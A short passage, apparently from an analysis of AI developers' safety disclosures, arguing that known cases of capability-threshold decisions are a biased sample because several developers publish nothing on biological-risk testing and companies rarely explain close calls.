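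The sample is badly biased, though, because all eight cases come from two companies that publish a lot. When Ho and Berg looked at eight developers in June 2025, they found that four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they had tested their models for biological risk. Outsiders could not dispute a threshold decision at those companies because they did not know whether one had been made. Companies also have more reason to announce that they took precautions without waiting for proof than to explain a close decision to leave a model in a lower tier, so outsiders may never have heard of the most questionable decisions.
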